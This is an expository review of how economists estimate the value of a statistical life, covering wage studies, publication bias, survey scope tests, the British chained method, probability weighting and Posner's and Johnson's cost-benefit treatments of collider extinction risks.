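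Leigh (1995) and Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) argued that an apparent premium for risk is often a premium for working in a particular industry. Some industries pay well for reasons unrelated to safety and may also be dangerous. Dorman, Hagstrom and Leigh tested this by adding a variable for each industry, so that differences in average pay between industries did not count as pay for danger. In many of these models the premium was no longer statistically significant.

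Viscusi and Aldy list nine other studies that added industry variables and still found a premium. In one, by Dillingham (1985), the estimate rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0023. Viscusi and Aldy also note that most of the risk data are industry averages. If the added variables divide industries as finely as the risk data do, no differences in risk are left to study.

This reply works well for union members, whose premium did not shrink when Dorman and Hagstrom used death-certificate data. For other workers, the premium fell and was no longer statistically significant. Viscusi and Aldy emphasize that the drop was not statistically significant, but the data are also too imprecise to rule out a premium of zero. A few earlier studies even found that nonunion workers earned less for riskier work. The evidence is therefore weakest for nonunion workers, who make up most of the American workforce.

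### Selective publication of high estimates

Economists expect dangerous jobs to pay more, so a researcher who finds no premium may suspect a mistake and try another model, or a journal may reject the paper. The average published estimate will then be too high. Meta-analysts look for this bias by comparing precise and imprecise estimates. If results were not selected in this way, the imprecise estimates should fall on both sides of the precise ones. If nearly all the imprecise estimates are higher, the low ones have probably gone unpublished.

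Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found so much selection that correcting for it cut the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%. Their corrected estimates were $1.3 million to $2.8 million in 2020 dollars. This challenge to wage studies would lower the value more than any other.

Later work mostly finds a smaller bias, at least in the United States. Doucouliagos and colleagues based their correction on 39 estimates from an international sample. Viscusi and Masterman examined 1,025 estimates and found strong bias outside the United States, where they think researchers may have favored results close to published American values. They found little bias in studies that used the American census of deaths. After correcting for selection, Viscusi (2018) found a central value of $8.8 million.

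Newbold and colleagues, including EPA economists, pooled ten American wage studies published between 1999 and 2019. Their main method, which gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for several estimates coming from the same study, yields a VSL of $8.4 million to $8.5 million. Two standard corrections for selective publication lower this to $7.8 million or $7.3 million, a cut of 8–14%. The size of the cut is uncertain because the standard errors are around $1 million, and the team describes its data as preliminary. Still, a cut of 70–80% looks hard to reconcile with these newer American studies.

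The OECD makes no correction for selective publication, because it considers the evidence limited and the methods unsettled. The usual tests assume that larger estimates have larger standard errors only if publication is selective. The OECD instead tried to limit the problem by including working papers and theses and keeping negative estimates.

### The newest averages

Recent reviews put the average estimate from wage studies at around $8 million, before adjusting for the latest inflation. The OECD mean for wage studies across all countries is $8.4 million in 2022 dollars. In 2025 prices, that mean and the American estimates by Newbold and colleagues, both corrected and uncorrected, range from roughly $9 million to $11 million. The official American values are higher, at about $14 million, partly because agencies raise them with real income growth as well as inflation.

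The estimates behind the averages differ widely. The economist Spencer Banzhaf combined 11 pooled estimates from six earlier reviews, including some that used surveys, and got a mean of $7.6 million, with a 90% interval of $2.0 million to $13.1 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* also combines wages, purchases and surveys, and gives base values of $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries.

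In the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, estimates from people's actual choices average $12.9 million in studies published before 2009 and $6.5 million in later ones. This drop may reflect a change in the mix of studies, because the later group includes more from poorer countries and adds studies of consumer purchases, which tend to give lower values.

### A check from cars and smoke detectors

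The OECD mean for studies of consumer purchases is $3.5 million, less than half the mean for wages, although it rests on few studies and is imprecise. Some of the gap arises because a purchase can show only the minimum that a buyer would pay for safety. Someone who buys a smoke detector must value the safety at no less than the price, but might have paid much more. One study of such purchases estimated the VSL at $0.77 million in 2000 dollars.

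Estimates based on seat belt use have a different drawback, since the burden on users is time and discomfort rather than money. Blomquist (1979) assumed that buckling up takes eight seconds and valued that time at a fraction of the driver's wage. His estimate of $1.0 million depends heavily on those assumptions.

Cars allow a better comparison with wages because buyers can choose among many levels of safety and researchers can see the prices. Two studies of car prices in the Viscusi and Aldy survey found VSLs of $3.8 million to $5.4 million in 2000 dollars. These are below the $7 million median for wages, but well above the $1.4 million to $2.1 million that would remain after a 70–80% correction.

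## Survey estimates and whether answers grow with the risk

Wage studies cover people of working age who risk accidents on the job. Many safety rules mainly protect older people from disease, and labor market data don't show what those people would give up for that protection. In a stated-preference survey, researchers ask people what they would pay for a hypothetical reduction in risk, or which of several reductions they would choose. Researchers can ask any group about any risk, including the retired and the sick. But Cropper and colleagues point out that people have less reason to think hard about an answer that has no consequences for them.

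### From a question to a dollar figure

In the most common type of survey, contingent valuation, researchers describe one product or policy and ask what it is worth to the respondent. They explain her current risk, how much the product or policy would reduce it, how long the protection would last and how she would pay.

Johannesson and Johansson (1996) surveyed more than 2,000 Swedish adults by telephone. The interviewer told each person the chance that someone of their age and sex would reach 75, and added that a 75-year-old lives for another 10 years on average. A medical treatment at 75 would raise this to 11 years. The interviewer asked, "Would you choose to buy this treatment if it costs SEK C", where C was an amount in Swedish kronor, payable in the year of the survey. Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues reproduce the question in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental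 Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999).

That question measures the value of extra life expectancy, but to estimate a VSL, researchers usually ask about a change in the risk of dying over a set period. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked Americans about a side-impact air bag that would lower their yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

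A yes to a single price shows only that a person would pay at least that much, so Corso and colleagues followed up with a second price. In one version, interviewers asked about $100 first, then about $200 if the person said yes or $50 if the person said no. Someone who accepted $100 but refused $200 would pay something between the two, while someone who accepted both would pay at least $200. After 129 interviews, the team decided its prices were too low and added a version that started at $400.

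Researchers then find the distribution of willingness to pay that best fits all these ranges. Corso and colleagues assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of willingness to pay follows a bell curve. For one group that considered a reduction of 5 in 100,000, the median willingness to pay was $159. Dividing this by the risk reduction gives a VSL of about $3.2 million.

The median is the price that half the group would pay, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because total benefits are the sum of what everyone would pay. The mean can be much higher than the median, about three times as high if the logarithm of willingness to pay has a standard deviation of 1.5. In that case, with a median of $159, about two-thirds of the mean would come from people willing to pay more than $800, the highest price in the air-bag survey. The data contain almost no information about how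 much more they would pay. Alberini (2005) uses four surveys to show how the VSL can depend on the assumed distribution, the choice between mean and median, and the treatment of outliers.

In choice experiments, a newer alternative, respondents choose repeatedly among options that differ in risk, cost and other features, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give to each feature. If lowering risk by 1 in 10,000 raises an option's appeal as much as cutting its price by $500, the VSL is $5 million. But a model that gives every unit of risk the same weight assumes that willingness to pay is proportional to the risk reduction, so researchers can test proportionality only if they let the weight vary with the size of the reduction.

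### Weak and strong scope tests

Suppose two groups have the same preferences. One says it would pay $50 to lower its members' risk of death by 1 in a million, and the other says it would pay $50 to lower the risk by 10 in a million. The first answer implies a VSL of $50 million and the second a VSL of $5 million, so the researcher's choice of risk reduction changes the estimate tenfold.

Scope tests check for this problem. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) distinguishes weak from strong scope sensitivity. A survey passes the weak test if the amounts people offer rise with the size of the risk reduction by more than chance would explain. It passes the strong test if they rise nearly in proportion. Offers of $50 for a risk reduction of 1 in a million and $60 for a reduction of 10 in a million could pass the weak test,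 but they imply VSLs of $50 million and $6 million.

The strong test is the right one for the VSL because economic theory predicts that payments for small risk reductions will be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction. In an essay reprinted in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Hammitt calculates that a typical American should pay at least 1.95 times as much to lower her risk by 2 in 10,000 as to lower it by 1 in 10,000.

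Researchers can run either test internally, by asking the same people to value both risk reductions, or externally, by asking a separate group to value each one. In an external test, nobody can adjust their second answer to look consistent with their first.

Economists disagree about how much a failure of the strong test matters. At the workshop where Hammitt's essay was presented, the economist Richard Carson argued that proportionality was desirable but not essential, because it comes from a textbook model and evidence from real markets is either absent or inconsistent with it. Only a failure of the weak test would disturb him. Hammitt replied that, without proportionality, people might conclude that it is better to deliver safety in small packets. If they would pay $50 for a reduction of any size, ten small reductions would be worth $500, but a single reduction of the same total size would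 be worth only $50. Carson's position is reasonable if the aim is to show that people value safety. But an agency that multiplies deaths by a single VSL needs to know what people would pay per unit of risk, and a survey that passes only the weak test does not establish that amount.

### Results of the tests

Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips (1985), in *The Value of Safety*, reported one of the first large tests, from a national survey in Britain. People imagined a bus trip abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of being killed, and said how much extra they would pay for a safer service. They would pay an average of £137 to lower the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to lower it by 7 in 100,000. The average payment rose by 13%, but it would have risen by 75% if it were proportional to the risk reduction. The VSL therefore fell from £3.4 million to £2.2 million. The median payment was £50 for both reductions.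 According to Hammitt, 42% of people gave the same amount for both, and 8% offered more for the smaller one.

Hammitt and Graham (1999) looked for every contingent-valuation study since 1980 that gave people a numerical health risk. They found 25, but only 14 reported how payments varied with the size of the risk reduction. Eight of those 14 concerned risks of death, and six of the eight passed the weak test. None of the 14 passed the strong test, because payments always rose much less than in proportion to the risk reduction, for nonfatal as well as fatal risks.

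In the same article, Hammitt and Graham reported their own telephone surveys about air bags. Krupnick and colleagues write that people would pay only 23% more for a risk reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000, and just 6% more for 15 in 10,000 than for 10 in 10,000. If willingness to pay were proportional to the risk reduction, the increases would be 100% and 50%.

In *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998) let people discuss safety and the main concepts in focus groups before they gave their answers. The amounts people said they would pay were still inadequately related to the size of the risk reduction. This is troubling for contingent valuation because few surveys can give respondents that much time.

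Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues surveyed 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, and Alberini and others (2004) later analyzed the answers together with those from an American survey. The team asked respondents whether they would pay a yearly amount for a product that would lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 or 5 in 10,000 a year for ten years. One group saw the larger reduction first and the other saw the smaller one first, so the team could run both internal and external tests. More people agreed to pay for the larger reduction, but willingness to pay was not proportional to the size of the reduction under any of the three statistical models the team tried. The VSL ranged from C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million. If those figures belong to the larger and smaller reductions respectively, people would pay about C$600 a year for the larger reduction and C$380 for one a fifth the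 size.

The table compares these results using scope elasticities calculated from the payments above. A scope elasticity is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the risk reduction grows by 1%. It is zero if people ignore the size of the reduction and one if they pay in proportion to it.

| Survey | Reductions compared | Increase in payment if proportional | Actual increase | Scope elasticity |
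|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones-Lee and colleagues, bus trip | 4 and 7 in 100,000 | 75% | 13% | 0.22 |
| Hammitt and Graham, air bag | 5 and 10 in 10,000 | 100% | 23% | 0.30 |
| Hammitt and Graham, air bag, higher initial risk | 10 and 15 in 10,000 | 50% | 6% | 0.14 |
| Krupnick and colleagues, Ontario | 1 and 5 in 10,000 a year | 400% | about 58% | about 0.28 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, a risk reduction ten times as large raises payment by only 58%, and the VSL falls by a factor of about six. The surveys differ in country, decade and product, but all their elasticities are far below one.

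Newer work has not changed the overall picture. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Lindhjem and others in which fewer than 20% of 405 VSL studies showed even weak sensitivity to scope. The rest did not necessarily fail a test, because some may never have run one, like 11 of the 25 studies that Hammitt and Graham found.

Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, tried to find the cause in a laboratory experiment with 99 students at the University of East Anglia. The students said what they would pay to avoid different chances of losing £75, having a temporary stomach complaint or going temporarily blind. The team also varied how it presented the chances, sometimes showing 1 in 10 as 100 in 1,000. Even with practice questions and diagrams, the students had fundamental problems valuing outcomes consistently when they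 were combined with probabilities. University students are probably better with numbers than most people, so the general public is unlikely to find the task easier.

### Why the answers change so little

Some respondents don't understand the numbers. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. People also rarely choose safety in measured amounts. For example, a driver may wear a seat belt without knowing how much it lowers her risk.

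Others may understand the numbers without believing them. Viscusi suggested in the 1980s that people combine the stated risk reduction with their own opinion of how well a product works. Suppose a driver already thinks an air bag would lower her risk by 10 in 100,000, and she averages that figure with the survey's. If the survey's figure doubles from 5 to 10 in 100,000, the reduction she believes in rises only from 7.5 to 10. The amount she will pay then rises by a third instead of doubling, even though it is proportional to the reduction she believes in. Hammitt points out that researchers can't work out her VSL in such cases unless they know what she believes.

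People might also treat risks below some threshold as zero, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory allows. Someone who stops worrying once her risk falls from 28 to 27 in 10,000 would pay nothing to lower it further. But Hammitt notes that thresholds could also make payments rise too fast, for example if someone ignores a reduction of 1 in 10,000 but cares about one of 2 in 10,000. So thresholds alone don't explain why payments rose too slowly in all 14 studies he and Graham reviewed.

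A tight budget is a weaker explanation. Payments of £137 or $159 are small compared with most people's incomes, and Balmford and colleagues cite studies in which answers were insensitive to scope even though income could not plausibly have limited them. Respondents may instead be expressing general support for safety. Critics of contingent valuation make the same argument about surveys in which people would pay almost the same amount to protect very different numbers of animals.

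### Dots and risk ladders

Corso and colleagues had the most success in making payments proportional to the reduction in risk. They recruited 1,456 Americans by dialing random telephone numbers, mailed them a packet and later interviewed 1,104 of them. In one half of the survey, an air bag lowered the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and in the other half from 2.0 to 1.5. The first reduction is twice as large as the second.

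The team also randomly gave people one of three visual aids or none. One group got a sheet of 25,000 dots, with comparisons to explain the number, such as the 25,000 days between birth and about age 70. Two other groups got ladders of familiar risks, including death in a fire (1.5 in 100,000 a year) and death by lightning (2 in 10 million). One ladder used a linear scale and the other a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk. Both ladders also described risks as one person in a community, such as a small town for 1 in 10,000 and a city for 1 in a million.

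| Visual aid | People | Median payment for 5 in 100,000 | Median payment for 10 in 100,000 | Scope elasticity | VSL from each reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | $232 | $256 | 0.14 | $4.6 million and $2.6 million |
| Linear ladder | 288 | $279 | $383 | 0.46 | $5.6 million and $3.8 million |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | $207 | $342 | 0.73 | $4.1 million and $3.4 million |
| Dots | 275 | $159 | $306 | 0.95 | $3.2 million and $3.1 million |

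Without a visual aid, people said they would pay almost the same amount for twice the risk reduction, whereas people shown the dots said they would pay nearly twice as much, so their two VSLs almost match. The dots and the logarithmic ladder passed both tests. The linear ladder failed both in the preliminary analysis but passed the weak test in the published version.

The result is encouraging but imprecise. The standard errors imply that the dot group would pay about 1.3 to 2.9 times as much for twice the safety (95% confidence interval), so payments could be proportional or could rise by only a third. The difference between the dots and no aid is of borderline statistical significance, and the experiment can't show that dots work better than the logarithmic ladder.

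The dots also changed how much people offered. For the smaller reduction, the median payment was $159 with the dots and $232 without an aid. If the dots helped people understand how small the risk was, the lower figure is closer to their real preferences. But a change this large shows that the VSL depends on how a survey displays the risk, even when the numbers are the same.

Other tests of visual and verbal aids have had mixed results. Loomis and duVair (1993) used risk ladders and pie charts to show reductions of 25%, 50% and 75%, and people offered more for larger reductions with both aids, which passes the weak test. Hammitt and Graham compared a risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, but the comparison made no difference to an external test. In a survey about cardiac arrests outside hospitals, people who used an array of dots offered less for the larger reduction, which fails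 even the weak test. So although dots worked in the air-bag survey, they may not work for other risks.

### Practice, screening and larger risks

Practice helps people understand a survey, but it hasn't made the amounts they would pay proportional to the reduction in risk. The Ontario survey showed risks on a grid of 1,000 squares. It covered ten years because people in focus groups struggled to picture their risk of death over a shorter time. Respondents added and erased squares, answered questions to check their understanding, and learned how far familiar steps such as cancer screening and lowering cholesterol would cut their risk. It prepared people more thoroughly than most surveys do, but it still failed the strong test.

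Researchers can also drop people who fail a comprehension question. This removes some careless answers, but many of the problem answers come from people who understood. A large number of Ontario respondents said they would pay nothing. Maureen Cropper, who presented the results, said refusing to pay was not linked to misunderstanding the probabilities. Those who were asked why they refused typically said that the risk reduction was too small or that they couldn't afford it. Screening also changes whose preferences count, because the people who remain are likely to be better educated and perhaps richer than the public a regulation protects.

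Instead of dropping people, analysts can use a latent-class model, which treats respondents as belonging to a few groups that answer in different ways and estimates those groups from the answers. In a choice experiment, for example, one group may weigh risk against cost while another always picks the cheapest option. The first group's VSL may then look more consistent with theory. But analysts still can't tell from the second group's answers what those people would pay for safety, so they have to leave them out or assign them a value from someone else.

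Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking about much larger risk reductions, of around 1 in 100. They cite an experiment in which people understood cancer risks of about 1 in 100 better than risks of 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later. The difference was greatest among people who were weak with numbers. Because the amount people will pay rises less than proportionally when reductions are large, they use data on income and initial risk to correct the answers and estimate the VSL for a small reduction.

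The correction worked in a computer simulation, where the team knew the true VSL beforehand. Real respondents may not follow the model that generated the simulated answers, and the simulation did not include misread questions. The approach also avoids the problem of small risks. An agency could use it to estimate what people should pay for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 if their preferences are consistent, but not to find out whether they would pay it.

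### The British chained method

The British government bases its value of a prevented fatality on the chained method, in which people are never asked to put a price on a small risk of death. Carthy and others introduced the method in 1999, and Balmford and colleagues explain that it divides the problem into two questions. In one, people compare a risk of a specified injury or illness with a risk of death, and adjust the risk of death until the two seem equally bad. In the other, they say what they would pay to avoid that injury or illness if it were otherwise certain to happen.

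Suppose a person considers a 1 in 100 risk of an injury as bad as a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Death is then 100 times as bad for her as the injury. If she would pay £15,000 to avoid the injury, chaining the two answers gives a VSL of 100 × £15,000, or £1.5 million.

The money question is easier than usual because it involves no probability, but people still have to think about probabilities when they compare the risks. A severe injury is easier to compare with death, but people may be unable to pay as much as avoiding it is worth to them. They can afford to avoid a mild injury, but then have to judge how many thousands of times worse death would be, and any error in that ratio produces a proportional error in the VSL.

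Only 167 people took part in the study by Carthy and others, yet its results have informed the values used by British departments and agencies responsible for transport, health, workplace safety, food and the environment. Thomas and Vaughan criticized the method in 2015 because it seems prone to anomalies, and members of the original team defended it strongly.

Balmford and colleagues ran the first large replication, with a nationally representative sample of 996 British parents. To test whether adding a step would change the answer, they included a double-chained version in which parents compared a minor illness with a major one, and then the major one with death. If answers are consistent, this version should give the same VSL as comparing an illness directly with death. But if people exaggerate each ratio by 50%, a single comparison makes the VSL 50% too high, and two comparisons make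 it 125% too high.

The large replication found anomalies in the chained estimates. Balmford and colleagues still see many advantages in the chained method over ordinary contingent valuation, but they conclude that nobody has yet developed a robust method. The British value therefore avoids one known problem of surveys but has another, and the replication has weakened the case for it.

### Survey values compared with wages

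Surveys usually produce a lower VSL than wage studies. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) compares the OECD's earlier meta-analysis of surveys with the values that American agencies take mainly from wages. The OECD's central figure was $3.0 million in 2005 dollars, with a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Updated to 2015, the central figure was about $4 million, while the American values were between $9 million and $10 million.

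Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap. The OECD value was 98 times average income per person, while the three American values were 156 to 166 times. The surveys imply that an average person would give up 1.0% of a year's income to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and the American values imply 1.6% to 1.7%. Robinson and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to how each side selected and combined its studies.

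The newer OECD base values of $7.1 million to $8.5 million are closer to the American ones, but they also draw on wages and purchases, so they are not evidence that people now give higher answers in surveys.

Insensitivity to scope makes the gap harder to interpret. If people offer similar amounts whatever the size of the risk reduction, surveys that ask about larger reductions will produce lower VSLs, and an average across surveys will partly reflect which reductions researchers chose. In the air-bag survey, answers from people without a visual aid implied a VSL of $4.6 million or $2.6 million, depending on the size of the reduction, while EPA's central value at the time was $5.8 million in 1997 dollars. The survey figures are medians, and the means would be higher.

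Supporters of surveys can fairly argue that a badly designed survey shouldn't discredit a good one. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, conclude that careful design and implementation can resolve many of the alleged problems. The air-bag survey supports this for visual aids, but the Ontario survey was also careful and still failed the strong test. A survey's VSL is therefore most credible when that survey passes the strong test, whatever its reputation for good design.

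### Answers about one-in-a-million risks

All the tests in the tables above used reductions of at least 4 in 100,000, which is 40 times as large as 1 in a million. Even the sheet of 25,000 dots is too coarse to show a one-in-a-million reduction, which would be a single dot across 40 such sheets. The smaller air-bag reduction is just over one dot on one sheet.

When the sums are small, even an error of some dollars can change the VSL greatly. A person with a VSL of $10 million should pay $10 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in a million. If she rounds her answer up to $20, her VSL doubles. If she answers $50 because she thinks any safety product is worth at least that much, it rises to $50 million.

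Extrapolating from larger risks can produce a wide range of values. Suppose a survey finds a VSL of $5 million for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000. With the elasticity of 0.95 from the dot group, the VSL for a reduction of 1 in a million would be about $6.3 million. With an elasticity of 0.2, close to the bus-trip result, it would be about $200 million. This assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the risk reduction shrinks by a factor of 100, which none of these surveys tested.

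The error could also go the other way. Some people in Ontario refused to pay because the risk reduction seemed too small, although it was at least 1 in 10,000 a year. With a reduction of 1 in a million, more people might dismiss the risk altogether, and their answers of zero would lower the average VSL.

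## Whether very small risks should be priced at the same rate

Agencies apply one VSL to every small risk. In surveys, people offer similar sums for tiny and larger reductions in risk, which implies a much higher VSL for the tiny ones. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner instead cut the value of a life about a hundredfold for the least likely disasters. Whether agencies are right to use one rate depends partly on why people offer similar sums for reductions of different sizes.

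### Confusion and fixed sums

If people simply misread small numbers, clearer surveys should solve the problem. The dots in the air-bag survey nearly solved it, but the careful preparation in Ontario did not.

Other people may understand the numbers and still name a fixed sum, either to show support or because it is all they want to spend on safety. Researchers could check for a fixed budget by offering ten safety devices together. A driver who would pay $50 for one device and has budgeted no more than that will offer about $50 for all ten.

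### Probability weighting

People might also understand small probabilities but care about them disproportionately. In rank-dependent utility, an alternative to expected-utility theory, people replace a probability q with a weight π(q). Experiments typically find that people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and react more to a change from 95% to certainty than to a change from 55% to 60%.

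Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2006), in *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted*, work out what this does to the VSL. For a person with wealth w and a chance p of dying, their formula becomes:

VSL = π′(1 − p) × [u(w) − v(w)] / [π(1 − p)·u′(w) + (1 − π(1 − p))·v′(w)]

The important new term is π′(1 − p), the slope of the weighting function at her chance of survival. If the slope is 4, she reacts to a small cut in risk as if it were four times as large. If she doesn't distort probabilities, the slope is 1 and the formula is the ordinary one.

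For the weights, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt use a function proposed by Drazen Prelec:

π(q) = exp[−γ(−ln q)^δ]

The constants γ and δ set the shape of the probability weighting function. With estimates from an earlier experiment on health, the slope is about 3.8 when the risk of death is 0.5%, which would raise a VSL of $10 million to about $38 million. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt advise caution because the experiment did not include probabilities as small as 0.5%.

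The effect can grow quickly at lower risks, as the table shows. The table uses γ = 1 and δ = 2/3, illustrative values chosen because they also give a slope of 3.8 at a risk of 0.5%. The VSL without weighting is $10 million, and the figures ignore the small change in the formula's denominator.

| Existing risk of death | Slope | VSL for a small reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | $30 million |
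| 1 in 200 | 3.8 | $38 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 | $66 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | $143 million |
| 1 in a million | 67 | $667 million |

With this function, a person would pay about $1,000 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk, which few people would do. The lower rows extend the function far beyond the probabilities in the experiment, so they illustrate how unstable the VSL becomes and are not estimates of what anyone would pay.

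Weighting also fails to explain the scope tests. It makes the VSL depend mainly on a person's existing risk, while the tests vary the size of the reduction. In the air-bag survey, this function predicts that people would pay about 92% more for twice the reduction, even if they thought only about car crashes. Respondents who had no visual aid offered 10% more. For the bus trip, the function predicts that payment would roughly double, because the safest bus almost eliminates the risk, but the actual increase was 13%.

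Probability weighting is a better fit for the survey by Smith and Desvousges, in which people offered more when their existing risk was smaller. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt point out that the slope of the weighting function falls as the existing risk rises, which would produce that pattern.

### Splitting one program into ten

An analyst could still follow the survey answers, arguing that a VSL should reflect the public's preferences and not the analyst's. But if the answers reflect preferences about safety, the value of the same protection should not depend on how an agency packages it.

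Hammitt's main argument in reply to Carson was that an agency could make a poor regulation look worthwhile by dividing it into smaller programs. With a scope elasticity of 0.2, ten programs that each lower a risk by 1 in a million would be worth 6.3 times as much as one program that lowers it by 10 in a million.

If tiny risks get a lower rate, splitting a risk reduction into smaller parts lowers its total value. At a VSL of $5 million, a reduction of 2 in a million is worth $10 per person. Splitting it into ten equal parts and valuing each at $50,000 per life makes each part worth one cent, or ten cents in total. A company could likewise make a hazard look harmless by presenting it as ten separate projects.

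The argument is weaker when the payments are large, because paying for one program leaves people with less money for the next. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when society faces several potential catastrophes and evaluates each one separately. The problem comes from limited budgets, though, so it hardly affects ten programs that cost each person a dollar or two.

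Someone who weights probabilities can also pass the test if she values the programs one after another. With the function above, she would pay about $4,640 to remove a risk of 10 in a million all at once. If she removed it in ten equal steps, she would pay $315 for the first and $1,000 for the last, and the total would be the same. The test therefore rules out a rate that depends on the size of the package, but not one that depends on the existing risk.

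The objection to basing policy on her preferences is that each step prevents the same number of expected deaths. An agency that followed her preferences would pay three times as much to eliminate the last of a hazard as to reduce a larger one by the same amount, so it would save fewer lives with its budget. A constant rate avoids both problems, which is a good reason to use one even if people's own choices are less consistent.

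Choosing a constant rate does not settle how high it should be. If workers weight probabilities when they choose jobs, VSL estimates from wage studies already reflect that weighting. Removing it by dividing a measured VSL of $10 million by a slope of 3.8 would leave $2.6 million. Treating the weighting as an error could therefore lower the VSL for ordinary risks too, but the evidence on the slope is too thin to support a specific correction.

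### Posner's price for human extinction

Posner used his lower value for an accident at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. In theory, its collisions could create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would convert the matter around it until the whole Earth was destroyed. Most experts consider this extremely unlikely.

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) goes through Posner's cost-benefit calculation for a particle collider. Posner values 6 billion lives at $50,000 each and doubles the total to allow for future generations. That puts the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He guesses that the collider's research is worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over ten years after discounting, against costs of $1.7 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year adds an expected loss of $500 million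 over the ten years, which turns a gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million.

*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) explains why Posner departs from the $7 million average in the literature. The studies come from rich countries, and the risk of extinction is smaller than any risk they cover. Posner also argues that the price of risk is not linear. Someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for $7,000 would want far more than 167 times that sum to play Russian roulette. But he writes that most people are "content to incur very small risks for negligible benefits". The Harvard Crimson quotes his explanation that people struggle to grasp tiny probabilities, so they would "ignore the risk completely and thus demand zero compensation for bearing it".

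The point about income is fair, but it cannot justify a cut this large. American and OECD values have been roughly 98 to 166 times average income. At those ratios, a value of $50,000 would imply an average world income of $300 to $510 a year, but the actual average was several thousand dollars.

People's indifference to tiny risks is also weaker evidence for a lower rate than it seems. At $7 million per life, a risk of 1 in 10 million is worth 70 cents, so a constant rate already predicts that people will accept such risks for negligible benefits. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that Posner's argument requires people to pay less per unit of risk, not just less in total. Parson adds that the lack of studies on such small risks is not evidence for a lower value. People also often exaggerate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk from a strangelet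 fits that description well.

The comparison with Russian roulette fails because the price per unit of risk rises only when risks are large. Parson notes that in standard models it becomes constant below a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Posner's own formula, which Stone reproduces, has the same property. It sets the value of avoiding a risk r at r/(1 − r)^10, so the price per unit of risk is 1/(1 − r)^10. That is about six times the ordinary rate in Russian roulette, 1% above it at 1 in 1,000, and almost equal to it at 1 in a million. Changing the exponent could not produce a hundredfold cut for tiny risks.

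The cut also leads to odd totals, because Posner applies it only to probabilities below 1 in a million. Parson describes Posner's estimate for a two-kilometer asteroid, which has a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking each year and would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion, five times Posner's figure for the death of everyone. The magazine Reason reports that in a talk Posner put the cost of a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for extinction.

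The collider shows why the cutoff is arbitrary. Its yearly risk of 1 in 10 million adds up to 1 in a million over ten years, which is where the lower value stops applying. An analyst could multiply the cost of the same accident by a hundred just by counting the risk over the collider's lifetime instead of year by year.

Posner's own explanation for society's failure to prepare for catastrophes also undermines the discount. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him on a "general tendency to ignore the catastrophic risks". If that neglect is a mistake, it is a poor reason to value the lives at less. Posner did intend $50,000 as a conservative figure, and Parson acknowledges that if precautions look worthwhile at that value, a higher one only strengthens the case. This justifies using the figure as a lower bound, but not as an estimate.

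### Johnson's reply

Johnson, a law professor, argues that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss. In his example, if someone dies from eating a peach that carried deadly bacteria, the loss is the same whether the odds were one in a billion or one in three. He applies this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole. At $5 million per life, he puts the loss of 6 billion people at $30 quadrillion, 50 times Posner's figure, before counting future generations.

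Johnson is right to reject the discount for very small risks, but his argument would also rule out a higher rate for large ones. If the VSL could never vary with the probability, people would have to accept the ordinary rate for Russian roulette. Johnson calls people irrational when their rate changes with the size of the risk, but demanding a higher rate for a large risk can be rational, so the case for a constant rate covers only small risks.

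The $30 quadrillion therefore makes sense only as a step in a calculation. If 6 billion people would each pay $5 to remove a 1 in a million risk, the total would be $30 billion. Nobody could pay $30 quadrillion to prevent certain extinction, since it is hundreds of times the world's yearly output. Johnson applies the value of a statistical life for an American worker to the whole world. With the $2 million per life that Posner used for the asteroid, the $30 billion falls to $12 billion.

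Johnson doesn't trust the total either. When he adds future generations, valued at $129,000 per person per year until the Sun destroys the Earth, he gets $3.87 septillion. He then suggests that the loss might be zero, because nobody would be left to suffer or grieve. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis "sheds little light" on the case.

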